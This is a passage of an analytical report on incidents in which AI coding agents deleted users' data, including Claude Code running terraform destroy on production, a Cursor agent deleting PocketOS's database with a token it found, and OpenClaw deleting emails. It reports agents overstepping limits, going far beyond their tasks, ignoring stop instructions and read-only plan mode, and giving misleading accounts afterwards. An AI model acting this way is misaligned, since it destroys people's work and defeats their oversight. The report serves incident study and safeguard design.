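*Agent Shell* is also the clearest example of an agent that misread the result of a deletion. The shell was working inside the temporary folder it was trying to delete. The command returned error 32, which on Windows means that another program is using the file, and the output line `TMP_STILL_EXISTS` confirmed that the folder was still there. The agent treated this as a minor failure to clean up. Yet the error messages listed places unrelated to the temporary folder, including the user's other projects and the Windows folder for system restore data. The quiet flag hid successful deletions, so the list showed only the paths that the command had tried and failed to delete.

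The agent had done more or less what Gupta recommended by checking, after it wrote, whether the folder still existed. The agent in the other Cursor case had built in the same check, with a Python instruction at the end of the line. Both checks tested only whether the intended change had happened. To find out what else had changed, an agent would need to compare the whole disk before and after. Even a perfect check would have come too late, because the write itself did the damage. Reading after each write can stop a series of commands before the next one does harm, but it can't prevent harm from a single command.

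### The home directory on a Mac

Gupta ended his post by saying that he was ready to pay for Claude, an AI "that doesn't accidentally delete my files". Commenters on frontpage replied with examples of Claude deleting things. It had removed a whole file when the user wanted to remove only one function or one test. It had discarded the latest saved version of a project while trying to correct it. One user watched it delete every file in a folder of database code to redo a task already marked as done. He stopped it only after the files were gone, but lost nothing because he had saved a version before every request. Another wrote that Claude had deleted a whole database without asking, and that automatic approval was definitely off. His comment alone can't confirm this, and he may have permanently approved that type of command earlier.

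The most serious report about Claude Code came in December 2025, when a Mac user wrote on Reddit that it had deleted his home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents, desktop and settings. The command he posted was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three names are ordinary project folders, but the shell replaces the tilde in the last with the path of the home directory before `rm` starts. The flag `-r` deletes folders with their contents and `-f` suppresses questions, as `/s` and `/q` do on Windows. The evidence is the user's own post, and the command is consistent with the damage he described.

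The danger was visible in the last two characters of the command, which involved no quoting error. `rm` works through its list from left to right, so the project folders would have gone first, probably in a fraction of a second. A home directory often holds hundreds of thousands of small files, which can take a minute or more to delete, so a person who understood the command as soon as it appeared might have saved a good part of the directory. But `rm` prints nothing while it succeeds, so the first sign of trouble would have been programs that could no longer find their settings. An approval prompt would have given the user more time, though the unexpected name would still have been listed after three he expected.

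The reports from Windows users share a cause that would not arise on a Mac, and some programmers take precautions against it. One commenter in the Hacker News thread never runs an agent in a Windows shell and uses a Linux system inside Windows instead, because he thinks language models know the Linux tools much better. The Reddit case suggests that this lowers the risk of only one kind of mistake, since `rm -rf` can still delete the wrong files if a single name in its list is wrong.

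### The wiped drive C of July 2026

The latest of these reports is also the hardest to assess. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Google's developer forum wrote that Antigravity had wiped drive C of a Windows 11 laptop on 21 July 2026. The agent had spent hours downloading scientific journal issues into local folders. After a minor download error, the user told it to stop, delete the working folders it had created in that session, and start again. The first sign of trouble was that the computer froze as files disappeared.

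The user also posted a long apology from the agent, which named the command as `rmdir /s /q \` and blamed a syntax error. The agent gave this account after the fact, and agents' accounts had already misled both Lemkin and Gupta. The lone backslash supports it, however. Exactly the same command appears in the preserved log behind the Cursor report, where it resulted from a mechanism that produces it every time. A user who made up the story would have had to guess that detail or copy it. A request to delete several folders at once is also when an agent would write a quoted path.

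The rest of the user's account is inconsistent about whether the tool asked for permission. The user first wrote that the software had automatic execution switched on "in its default configuration", so the command ran silently. Another forum member objected that Antigravity asks before it runs terminal commands unless the user has automated that. The user later complained that the tool asks for permission so often that it "conditions the user to click 'approve'". Both descriptions are possible, perhaps for different commands, but they differ on what closed the veto window. If the command ran automatically, the window lasted as long as the deletion, perhaps a minute or two on a system drive, and the user had no reason to be looking. If there was a prompt, the user closed the window by clicking "approve".

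The first post reported a "total and irreversible" loss, including decades of personal files that were not in the cloud. The user later said they had recovered most of the files from the cloud. The agent's apology mentions personal folders that it had access to, while the user says that it deleted Windows and that the motherboard's firmware needed a reinstall. Windows protects most of its system files even from administrators, so this command is unlikely to have deleted the whole operating system. It could quite plausibly have damaged Windows enough to require a fresh installation, as happened to the Cursor user. The firmware sits on a chip that `rmdir` can't reach, so if it needed repair, something else went wrong during the recovery. These discrepancies don't mean that the deletion didn't happen. People who have just lost their files often write angry and inaccurate reports, and this user's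 later corrections weakened their own case, which is some evidence of honesty. But the post can't show how fast the deletion ran or who approved it.

Other Antigravity users have reported similar losses on the same forum. In the thread *Antigravity Delete My C*, one says that he lost two months of development work and had earlier lost his "wallets", presumably cryptocurrency wallet files. Another wrote that a drive "began deleting all of my files". The wording suggests that this user saw the deletion while it was running, which is rare in these accounts. Someone replied in the thread that Google's internal teams would investigate, and asked users to file reports through the product's feedback tool.

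## Why did an engineer who was watching let Claude Code destroy his live systems?

Alexey Grigorev had a better chance to stop the deletion than the users who lost whole drives, who would have had to spot a stray backslash within seconds. On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code wrote in plain English that it was going to run `terraform destroy`. He read the message and let the command run because it seemed sensible. The command deleted the servers, network and database of an online course platform while a course was in progress.

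Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community whose free courses in data and machine learning engineering have drawn more than 100,000 people. He maintains the platform alone, on the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). He also teaches Terraform, the tool that carried out the deletion. In early March he published a timeline of the night in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and he added details in a later interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

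### How Terraform keeps track of what exists

With Terraform, an engineer describes cloud systems in text files instead of setting them up by hand on the provider's website. The command `terraform plan` compares the description with what exists and lists the changes it would make, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes what Terraform manages. To do this, Terraform needs a record of what it has created, which it keeps in a state file. *Purpose of Terraform State*, by Terraform's maker HashiCorp, gives the example of an entry that links the name `aws_instance.foo` in the description to a real server with the ID `i-abcd1234`. Early prototypes relied on tags attached to the cloud resources instead, but HashiCorp dropped the idea because not every resource can carry a tag.

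Suppose the description asks for one server and one database, and both are running. If the state file lists them, Terraform plans no changes. If the file is missing, Terraform has no record of them and plans to create a second server and a second database.

`terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in the same state file and, according to HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure*, leaves alone anything the project doesn't manage. So the same command deletes the duplicates if the file lists the duplicates, and the live systems if it lists the live systems.

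By default, Terraform keeps its state file in the folder where the engineer runs it. HashiCorp's *State* recommends remote storage instead, partly because a local file can get lost. Grigorev had recently changed computers and assumed his state file was already in remote storage, but it was still on the old machine.

### The list that was too long

That evening he wanted to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He told Claude Code to add it to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform, so both could share one private network. The agent advised him to keep them apart. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

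Following the advice would very likely have prevented the loss. A new Terraform project starts with an empty state file, so the missing file wouldn't have caused duplicates. Grigorev would then have had no reason to fetch the old one that night. But he couldn't have foreseen this when he made the decision, and nothing was about to be deleted at that point.

He began deploying at about 10 p.m. and let the agent run both `terraform plan` and `terraform apply`. He told Rootly that he was using the mode that skips permission prompts. He expected the plan to create five or six resources, but it listed about a hundred, and the agent began applying it while he was still taking this in. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. The agent answered that Terraform had no record of any existing resources. By then it had created some duplicates, but the live systems were unharmed.

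Grigorev's veto worked this time, even though he looked at the plan only once the apply was already running. That is certainly a bad habit, and one Hacker News commenter in dsr12's *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026) called it "insane". But Grigorev could see the mistake from a single number, without knowing which of the hundred resources was wrong. Being a few seconds late did little harm, because surplus resources can be deleted.

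### An archive in the wrong folder

Next, to remove the duplicates, he asked the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to find out which resources were new and to delete only those. According to the interview, he also told it that this was production, not to touch it, and to show him the list first. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. Grigorev doesn't mention seeing a list in either of his accounts. His instructions, like Lemkin's code freeze, existed only as text in the chat.

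Meanwhile he archived the Terraform folder on the old computer, including the state file, and copied the archive to the new one. He thought the cleanup was finished and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the duplicates with the originals. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, and the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing.

In the example with one server and one database, the state file had listed the duplicate pair but now listed the original pair. Running `terraform destroy` would therefore delete the live systems and leave any remaining duplicates running, the opposite of what Grigorev wanted.

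This step would have been hard for him to catch. Unpacking takes only a moment and doesn't look like a deletion, and he had just told the agent to use the archive. An engineer asked whether to overwrite `terraform.tfstate` would probably have hesitated, but nothing in his accounts suggests that he was asked.

### What the announcement left out

Some of the duplicates were difficult to delete individually. The agent wrote that it could not delete them this way and would run `terraform destroy`. It added that Terraform had created the resources, so "destroying them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI". Grigorev thought this was logical and didn't stop the agent.

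In the interview, he remembered the agent complaining that deleting things one by one was boring and asking whether it should just run `terraform destroy`, and he recalled thinking, "Let's nuke it." Whether the agent asked affects how long he had to intervene. If it asked, it would have waited for his answer, but if it only announced the command, it could have started within a second or so, since he had turned the prompts off. The post was written closer to the event and is probably the better record. In both versions, he read the message, considered it and agreed with it.

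He probably also had some time to stop the command after it started. Deleting a single server takes 31 seconds in HashiCorp's tutorial, with a progress line every ten seconds, and Grigorev's command was removing a whole platform. His accounts don't give the duration. Stopping it partway might have saved some of the systems, but not a database that AWS had already begun deleting, because AWS doesn't let customers cancel that.

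A person's response time is the time it takes to notice, understand and act. Grigorev noticed the announcement almost immediately and could have acted with one keystroke. But he didn't understand the danger because nothing on the screen showed that the state file had changed, so more time to read the announcement wouldn't have helped.

In the agent's sentence, "them" meant the duplicates. But `terraform destroy` on its own covers everything in the state file, whatever the person or the agent intends. In its announcement, the agent didn't mention which resources the file listed, how many there were, or that it had replaced the file since the cleanup began. The reason it gave also applied to the live database, which Terraform had created too.

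Running `terraform plan -destroy` first would have shown the problem, since HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* explains that it lists everything that would be deleted without deleting anything. Even plain `terraform destroy` prints this list with a total, warns that there is no undo, and waits for someone to type "yes". But Grigorev's timeline describes the fatal command as an "auto-approve" command, and according to phoenixNAP's *terraform destroy Command*, that option makes Terraform create the plan and carry it out immediately. By then, neither Claude Code nor Terraform was waiting for Grigorev's approval.

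Grigorev might not have caught the mistake from a quick glance at the names in Terraform's plan. The duplicates came from the same description as the live systems, so a line about deleting the database would have looked much the same for either. The IDs would have differed, but few people know their servers' IDs by heart. The number of resources in the plan would have revealed the mistake. Terraform checks its state file against the real systems before every operation, so the plan would have left out any duplicates the agent had already deleted. With the right state file, it should have listed only the few resources left over. With the wrong one, it would have listed the whole platform, probably not far short of the hundred resources that had made Grigorev stop the agent less than an hour earlier.

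Reading the total was also safer than using Terraform's `-target` option, which looks more cautious because it limits a deletion to a named resource and whatever depends on it. With the swapped state file, the name of a leftover duplicate would have pointed to its live counterpart, so the agent could have deleted the real database while trying to delete the copy.

### A backup that only AWS could see

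The command finished at about 11 p.m. Grigorev believed it had removed only the duplicates until he refreshed the course website and it didn't load. In the AWS console, the database, network, load balancers and servers were gone. He asked the agent where the database was, and it replied that the database had been deleted.

He didn't panic at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. But the console showed no backups. The event log listed one from 21 hours earlier, but nothing opened when he clicked on the entry. He hadn't known that deleting a database on AWS also deletes its automated backups by default. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, only snapshots that the customer made by hand survive under that default. Terraform has the same default. GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* proposes changing it in the company's own setup, in case Terraform one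 day deletes a database by accident.

Grigorev upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and got an answer within 40 minutes. Around 12:30 a.m., AWS confirmed that it still held a snapshot he couldn't see. A support engineer spent 40 to 60 minutes on the phone with him, then passed the case to an internal team. The snapshot appeared in his console the next evening, about 24 hours after the deletion, and he rebuilt the database from it. The table of students' answers alone had 1,943,200 rows. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards, and he reported that all the homework assignments were visible again. If the snapshot was the one from 2 a.m., it would have lacked anything students submitted later on the 26th, but he doesn't mention a gap.

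AWS's reference for the deletion command says that the automated backups "can't be recovered", and AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* repeats this. But by June 2026 the latter page also advised customers to contact support immediately after an accidental deletion, because recovery might be possible for up to six days. It isn't clear whether that advice was there in February.

One commenter in dsr12's thread, who had worked at AWS for many years, was surprised and rather concerned that the recovery had worked, since customers who delete data expect it to be gone. He later suggested that support had only helped Grigorev find the final snapshot that AWS takes by default before deleting a database. This doesn't fit Grigorev's description very well, because a final snapshot stays in the customer's AWS account, where Grigorev had looked and found nothing, and AWS told him that the request was to delete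 everything.

So Grigorev could still prevent permanent loss after the database was deleted, but nothing on his screen showed this. He had to consider that the older courses' data might be gone for good, and was already working out how to rescue the current course's data. Within about an hour he asked the company that held the data, whereas Lemkin had believed his agent when it told him that a rollback was impossible.

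### Whose mistake it was

"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote. He had treated planning, applying and destroying as work he could delegate. In his view, this removed the last layer of safety, and he now runs every destructive command himself. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, he said he hoped others would learn from his mistakes. Anthropic had not responded to Nolan's request for comment when the article appeared.

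Much of the public reaction was harsher than his own verdict. One Hacker News commenter thought that letting the agent run `terraform destroy` proved that he didn't understand the command, which is hard to believe of someone who teaches Terraform. He knew what the command did but not which state file was in the folder, and without that fact his expertise couldn't help him. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* also blamed poor supervision and overly broad permissions. It doubted that the agent, or a junior administrator in its place, would have had the context to understand what the second website meant.

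This excuse is weaker than it sounds, because the agent had more of the relevant information than Grigorev did. Earlier in the session it had explained to him that Terraform had no record of existing systems, and then it had unpacked the file that filled in that record. Unless the software had condensed the conversation in the meantime, both facts were in the text the model was working from, along with the instruction to leave production alone. The agent could also have run `terraform plan -destroy` in a few seconds.

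In a second discussion, vanburen's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including database* (2026), one commenter argued that the agent had followed the state file logically and "wasn't wrong. It just wasn't checked." That's true of Terraform, which deleted what the file listed, but much less true of the agent, which was supposed to delete only the new resources and had itself put the wrong file in place.

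Grigorev doesn't blame Claude, and he is right that he was responsible. He had overruled its advice, turned off the prompts and mentioned the archive before checking that the cleanup was over. But the database was deleted because Claude unpacked the production state file into that folder and then ran `terraform destroy`. Grigorev told Rootly that he would never have done that if he had been working by hand, "because I know exactly what that does".

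Another commenter in vanburen's thread objected that it's easy to delete live systems with Terraform without any AI, and engineers did so before there were agents. But an engineer who unpacks the archive and runs the command by hand has a chance to see how the two steps are connected. Grigorev saw only the command, and the agent didn't mention the unpacking when it described the command to him.

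## Could anyone have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS?

On 24 April 2026, two months after Grigorev's database was deleted, an agent deleted PocketOS's live database with a single web request. Grigorev had read an announcement before his deletion, but PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, mentions no warning in his account. Car rental businesses use PocketOS's software to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. Crane was using the agent built into Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and the database was on Railway, a cloud provider.

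Crane described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway responded on its blog with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on which request deleted the data but not on who was to blame. Neither includes a log of the session, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane's account is the only source for what the agent did before the request.

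### From a staging task to the live database

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit what Crane calls a credential mismatch, presumably meaning that one part of the system was using a password or key that another part didn't accept. The usual remedy is to correct the setting, but the agent set out to delete a volume, the storage space where Railway keeps a database's files. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services.

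The agent then ran `curl`, a program that sends web requests, to call Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. Apart from the address and the token, the request contained only this:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

The request is written in GraphQL, where all operations normally go to the same address and the text names the one to perform. `mutation` marks a request that changes something, `volumeDelete` is the operation, and the rest is the volume's ID (shortened here, as in Crane's post). Anyone reading the line could see that it would delete a volume, but they would have had to look up the ID to find out that the volume held live data.

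In its confession, the agent wrote that it had expected the deletion to affect only staging. It may have picked the wrong ID, or staging and production may have shared one volume. A Hacker News commenter on Crane's post concluded that they shared one, because the agent also wrote that it hadn't checked whether they did. If so, the agent was right that the volume belonged to staging, and a token limited to staging could probably have deleted it too.

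### Friday the 24th

Crane wrote that it was Saturday, that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", and that 23 April was the day before the incident. That points to Friday 24 April, the date in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. The post went up at about 18:15 UTC on Saturday 25 April, which fits that date. The number in its X address encodes this time, and a FreeBSD Forums thread of the same title preserves the address.

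Other dates seem to come from when the story spread. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) describes the Sunday of the recovery as "the day after the initial incident", which would put the deletion on Saturday 25 April. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) carries the date 27 April.

### What took nine seconds

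Crane wrote that the agent had deleted everything in a single API call, then added, "It took 9 seconds." He later refers to "a 9-second API call". Taken literally, the figure covers only the request, and Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* uses it that way. Notebookcheck, however, reports that the incident took nine seconds "from start to finish", which would include the search for a token.

The nine seconds could cover the delete request alone or everything from the agent's error to the deletion. Nine seconds is long for one request, but Railway was also deleting the backup records linked to the volume and may not have responded until it finished. It is short for an agent to hit an error, search the files and write a command, because each step needs a new response from the model. Crane doesn't explain how he measured the time, so it's unclear which he meant.

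Neither reading would have given a person at the screen enough time. If the request took all nine seconds, the developer in the invented example at the start of this report, who needed eight seconds to react, could have interrupted `curl` before it finished. That would probably not have stopped Railway's servers, because `curl` sends its message almost immediately and then only waits for an answer. If the nine seconds included the search, the command was on the screen for even less time. Either way, a person would have had to interrupt the command before the request left the machine, which probably happened within a second of the command starting.

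Those eight seconds also left too little time to look up the volume's ID, and someone who knew the agent was working on staging would have had little reason to check.

An approval prompt in Cursor would have given someone time to stop the deletion, but it is unclear whether there was one. In a later post quoted by a Hacker News commenter, Crane wrote that the agent "wasn't autonomous" and was in plan mode. According to his article, Cursor markets this mode as read-only until the user approves a plan. Some commenters thought he was exaggerating, but others had seen agents edit files in modes that were supposed to forbid it. A read-only rule is also difficult to apply to `curl`, because developers use the same program to fetch documentation and to delete a database. If Crane was right about the mode, a control that should have given him unlimited time to intervene failed.

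### Ten minutes, thirty hours, two days

| What happened | How long it took | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion | 9 seconds | Crane |
| From the deletion until Crane alerted Railway | Under 10 minutes | Crane |
| Waiting to hear whether recovery was possible, when Crane posted | "30+ hours" | Crane |
| From the deletion until Crane announced the recovery | A little over two days | Dates in Leib and Tom's Hardware |
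| The restoration, once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane | 30 minutes | Both men, in Leib |

Crane said he had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data, which is probably an overstatement. Information Age calls PocketOS an American company, and if Crane was in the United States, Friday afternoon began no earlier than 16:00 UTC, about 26 hours before his post went up. He may have rounded up, or added to the text after posting it. OECD and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both wrongly report the 30 hours as the length of an outage. By the time Crane posted, he had restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their records.

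Because of those gaps, the rental companies had no record of people who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up in the previous three months were no longer in the database, but the payment service was still billing them.

Railway still had a copy of the data after the deletion. According to Abdelwahab, it keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Crane had relied on Railway's documentation, which stated that wiping a volume also deleted its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the API call had only made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He didn't explicitly say which copy Railway restored from, but Tom's Hardware reported that the data came back, apparently in full.

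So the deletion only looked irreversible, as Grigorev's had. Grigorev knew within two hours that a snapshot existed, but Crane, who had raised the alarm faster, still had no answer on Saturday. He wrongly guessed that Railway either knew the data was gone or had no means of recovering it.

It isn't clear why the answer took so long. Crane told ABC News that Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, had the data back within 30 minutes of finding out. But Crane's first post already included a reply from Cooper, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible", along with a complaint that Cooper had not responded publicly. Perhaps Cooper saw the alert on Friday and joined the recovery only on Sunday. In any case, the technical work accounted for little of the delay.

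### The dashboard and the API

A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to restore it. The same deletion through the API took effect immediately, "with no way to undo it", as Abdelwahab put it. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour window to API deletions. Under that rule, Crane's ten minutes would have fallen well within the window, and he could have restored the database himself on Friday afternoon.

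Customers could easily have missed the difference. Railway had advertised the grace period to engineers who had accidentally deleted their production systems, in an earlier post by Abdelwahab. He wrote that such accidents were not "a skill issue" and blamed the tools. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane made much the same argument against Railway.

Railway's defence is that the API did what it does for every caller. Companies write scripts that create and remove cloud resources automatically, and these scripts depend on Railway carrying out any request with a valid token. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent got the same result as such a script. But a programmer decides what a script does and can test it beforehand. The agent made its decision during the task, so it needed the grace period at least as much as a person using the dashboard did.

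A delay needn't break anyone's scripts either. One Hacker News commenter said his own service disconnects data at once but erases it 24 hours later, so scripts can proceed as if it were already deleted. Another thought instant deletion might have been acceptable before agents, since people who called an API generally understood the consequences. A third replied that it had never been acceptable and that the large providers had learned this long ago.

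Cooper told ABC News that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint", an older part of the API without the delay. That explains the gap but counts against Railway, because the endpoint still accepted requests made with customers' tokens.

### How far a stored token reaches

Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it gave its holder unlimited rights, and that customers couldn't restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab disagreed. Railway offered tokens for an account, a workspace (a team's area) or a project, and customers could limit project tokens to a single environment. Railway also supported OAuth, which lets an outside application act for a user with only the permissions the user has granted. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, the broadest option. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious and that the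 easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required.

Crane was therefore wrong that tokens couldn't be limited to an environment. But he needed a token that allowed only certain actions, and Railway's narrower tokens restricted only where the holder could act. Suppose a company's script sets up a web address for each new customer. The addresses belong to the live product, so the script's token must work in production. Nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that such a token could be allowed to add an address but not to delete a volume. If PocketOS had picked a production token for this one project and left it in the same file, the agent could probably have sent the same request with the same result, though the company's other projects would have been safer. A staging token might have blocked the deletion, but it couldn't have set up live addresses.

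Several commenters blamed PocketOS for keeping the token where an agent could read it. One added that even a token that could only change domains would have been dangerous, since it could cut customers off from the product. The criticism is fair, but keeping credentials away from an agent is harder than it sounds. Another commenter ran Claude Code in a sandbox that let it read only the folders he had chosen. As a test, he asked it to find its own API key, the credential it used to access his employer's paid account. The agent searched for the characters that such keys start with and, within a couple of minutes, found one in its own settings folder, which he had let it read because he thought the program needed it. He deleted his keys and admitted that he hadn't fixed the problem.

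### Would a confirmation have helped?

Crane complained that Railway's API had no confirmation step, such as a request to type DELETE. Developers found this odd, because programs call an API and nobody is there to type. On The Daily WTF, a site about programming blunders, one pointed out that AWS asks people to type "delete" in its web console but doesn't enforce this in its API. A commenter on Hacker News called the problem "a privilege issue, not an execution issue." He argued that the agent would have answered yes if the API had asked "Are you sure?", and would have made two calls if the API had required two.

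This is convincing for a bare yes-or-no question, which gives the agent no new information, but less so when the API's reply contains something the agent didn't know. Another commenter had built APIs that respond to a dangerous request with a list of what it would delete and a random code that the caller must send back before anything happens. If the agent believed it was deleting a staging volume, a reply naming PocketOS's live database would have contradicted that belief before it sent back the code. A different commenter said an agent might stop and rethink at this point, or might treat the extra step as part of the job. Nobody in the discussion had tested which is more likely.

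Crane wanted confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type a name, so a text message to the owner's phone is a better barrier, provided the agent can't read the owner's messages. In the discussion, he argued that every destructive action should need a person. One person replied that providers might then as well remove deletion from their APIs, since nobody could automate it. Another asked how a provider would tell a person from an agent holding that person's credentials. That again depends on what the agent can access.

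Crane also complained that the agent had violated written rules, both Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project rules. The only rule about destructive actions that he quotes, from the agent's confession, forbids destructive git commands. Git is a program for saving versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. Another rule told the agent never to guess, but one commenter objected that a model can't follow this rule if it can't tell when it is guessing. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation described guardrails that could stop dangerous commands. He doesn't say whether these were switched on, so his evidence against Cursor is weaker than his evidence against Railway, which admitted the gap in its API.

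### Decisions that left more time

The people who could have prevented the loss had all made their decisions before Friday afternoon, under no time pressure. PocketOS could have checked what the token allowed when creating it, or kept it in a password manager instead of a file. Without the token, the agent could not have sent the request, whatever it had concluded about the credential mismatch. Railway could have extended the 48-hour window to the API when it introduced the window for volumes in the dashboard.

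The easiest precaution was to keep a recent copy of the database with another provider, which didn't require anyone to foresee what an agent might do. Crane's critics repeatedly cited the 3-2-1 rule, which calls for three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy off site. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, so a failed disk or an employee's mistake could have hurt it nearly as badly. A nightly copy outside Railway would have limited the loss to a day's bookings at most, even if the agent had found the token and Railway had kept nothing.

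## What happened when people were away, or tried to stop the agent?

At PocketOS, a person would have had about a second to stop the agent. In three other cases the agent worked for minutes, and its user had time to intervene. Buck Shlegeris had left his laptop but came back while the agent was still running. A Cursor user and Summer Yue each typed instructions that their agents didn't follow. Only Yue is known to have limited the damage, and she had to run to the computer to do it.

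### Ten minutes away from the laptop

Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In 2024 he was using a simple agent, a program that let Claude run shell commands and read their output. Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot* quotes his post on X describing what it did. He wanted to reach his desktop computer but didn't know its address on his home network, so he asked the agent to find it and log in over SSH, the standard way to open a command line on another computer. Then he walked away and forgot about it.

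When he came back ten minutes later, the agent had found the desktop and logged in, which was all he had asked for. It had then looked around the system and started upgrading software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The upgrade was slow, so it investigated why. When the upgrade finished and the machine still lacked the new kernel, the agent edited the settings of GRUB, the program that loads the operating system at startup.

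A plain agent loop ends when the model replies without requesting another tool call. The loop doesn't compare the next command with the original request, so if the model keeps proposing commands after the task is done, the harness keeps running them. Upgrading a kernel also takes administrator rights, so the agent must have been able to use them with nobody at the keyboard.

Shlegeris wrote that by this point he was "amused enough to just let it continue". Afterwards the desktop no longer started. His absence explains how the upgrade got so far, but he was back before the agent had finished. An edit to the GRUB settings has no effect until the machine restarts. If the desktop was still running when he returned, he could have ended the session and taken as long as he needed to check the settings before restarting. His post doesn't make clear who restarted the machine.

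Grigorev misunderstood what his agent was about to do, whereas Shlegeris could see that his agent had gone far beyond the request and let it continue out of curiosity. He probably risked little, because a computer that won't start usually still has its files, and its owner can often repair it from a USB stick. Neowin reported that the agent's assigned duties included software updates, but according to Shlegeris's own post, the task was only to log in.

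### "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING"

The Cursor case is harder to reconstruct. In December 2025 a user posted *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* on Cursor's forum. Most of the post is an incident report that the user had told the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to write about itself. The report is dated 8 December but gives no clock times. The user thought the agent had done "a decent job", which gives the report a little more weight. But they describe the original task differently: the user mentions hung processes on a remote machine, while the agent mentions a new feature for a status dashboard.

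According to the agent's report, after the user asked why the dashboard showed two test runs as still in progress, the agent mistook some folders for stale leftovers and ran `rm -rf` on them. The folders held log files that git was tracking, and 69 files went missing. The agent then did the same on a second machine. While trying to repair the damage, it made git commits that it failed to push and started the automated tests several times, so duplicate runs competed with each other.

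The user then wrote, "get everything into the correct state to run and DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran `pkill`, which ends running programs by name, and tried to start processes again. It also ended processes on the second machine, although the user had told it to touch only the first.

The message evidently reached the model, since the agent replied to it, but it wasn't simply an order to stop. The first half of the sentence asked for "the correct state", which an agent can produce only by running commands, and the second half seemed to forbid that. The user may have meant that the agent should clean up without starting the tests. If so, the `pkill` commands were defensible, because they could remove the duplicates. Starting processes or working on the second machine wasn't defensible on any reading.

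The user said that most of the damage happened in Cursor's supposedly read-only plan mode. In its report, the agent quoted the rule it received in that mode, which forbids edits and any tools that aren't read-only "until explicitly instructed". If plan mode was only that rule, the harness wasn't blocking anything, and the model had to judge whether an instruction had lifted it. The model could have taken a message beginning "get everything into the correct state" as such an instruction.

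A member of Cursor's team replied that this looked like a critical bug in how the product enforced plan mode, and that it differed from an earlier complaint in which Cursor had left plan mode without the user asking. They asked for the call IDs, a screenshot, and confirmation that the screen had shown plan mode at the time. The user did not answer in the thread, which closed automatically 22 days after the last reply. Cursor took the report seriously but never publicly confirmed it. The report still makes Crane's claim that his agent was in plan mode somewhat easier to believe.

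The lasting damage was modest. Git restored the files on the first machine, and tests were running there again. The second machine still needed manual repair, and the user may have lost the data from a test run that was in progress.

### The run to the Mac mini

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer and can act without waiting for a prompt (Krebs on Security, 2026). People usually talk to it through a messaging app. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, and she was writing to it from her phone.

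A Meta executive had used OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then connected it to her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting email. On 23 February 2026 she wrote on X that she had watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox" and couldn't stop it from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in the post, which PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) reproduces. At the computer she ended the agent's processes by hand. She also shared screenshots of the stop messages that had failed.

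The post gives no clock times, so readers can't tell exactly how long this took. She had time to see the deletions, send several messages, give up on the phone and reach another machine, which probably took a minute or more. A working stop button would have saved much of whatever she lost.

The extent of the loss is uncertain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts it at hundreds of emails in an AI-written summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* identifies the account as Gmail. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in the trash for 30 days, but a program can erase them immediately, and the reports don't establish whether the agent moved the emails to the trash or permanently erased them.

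### Which words stopped OpenClaw

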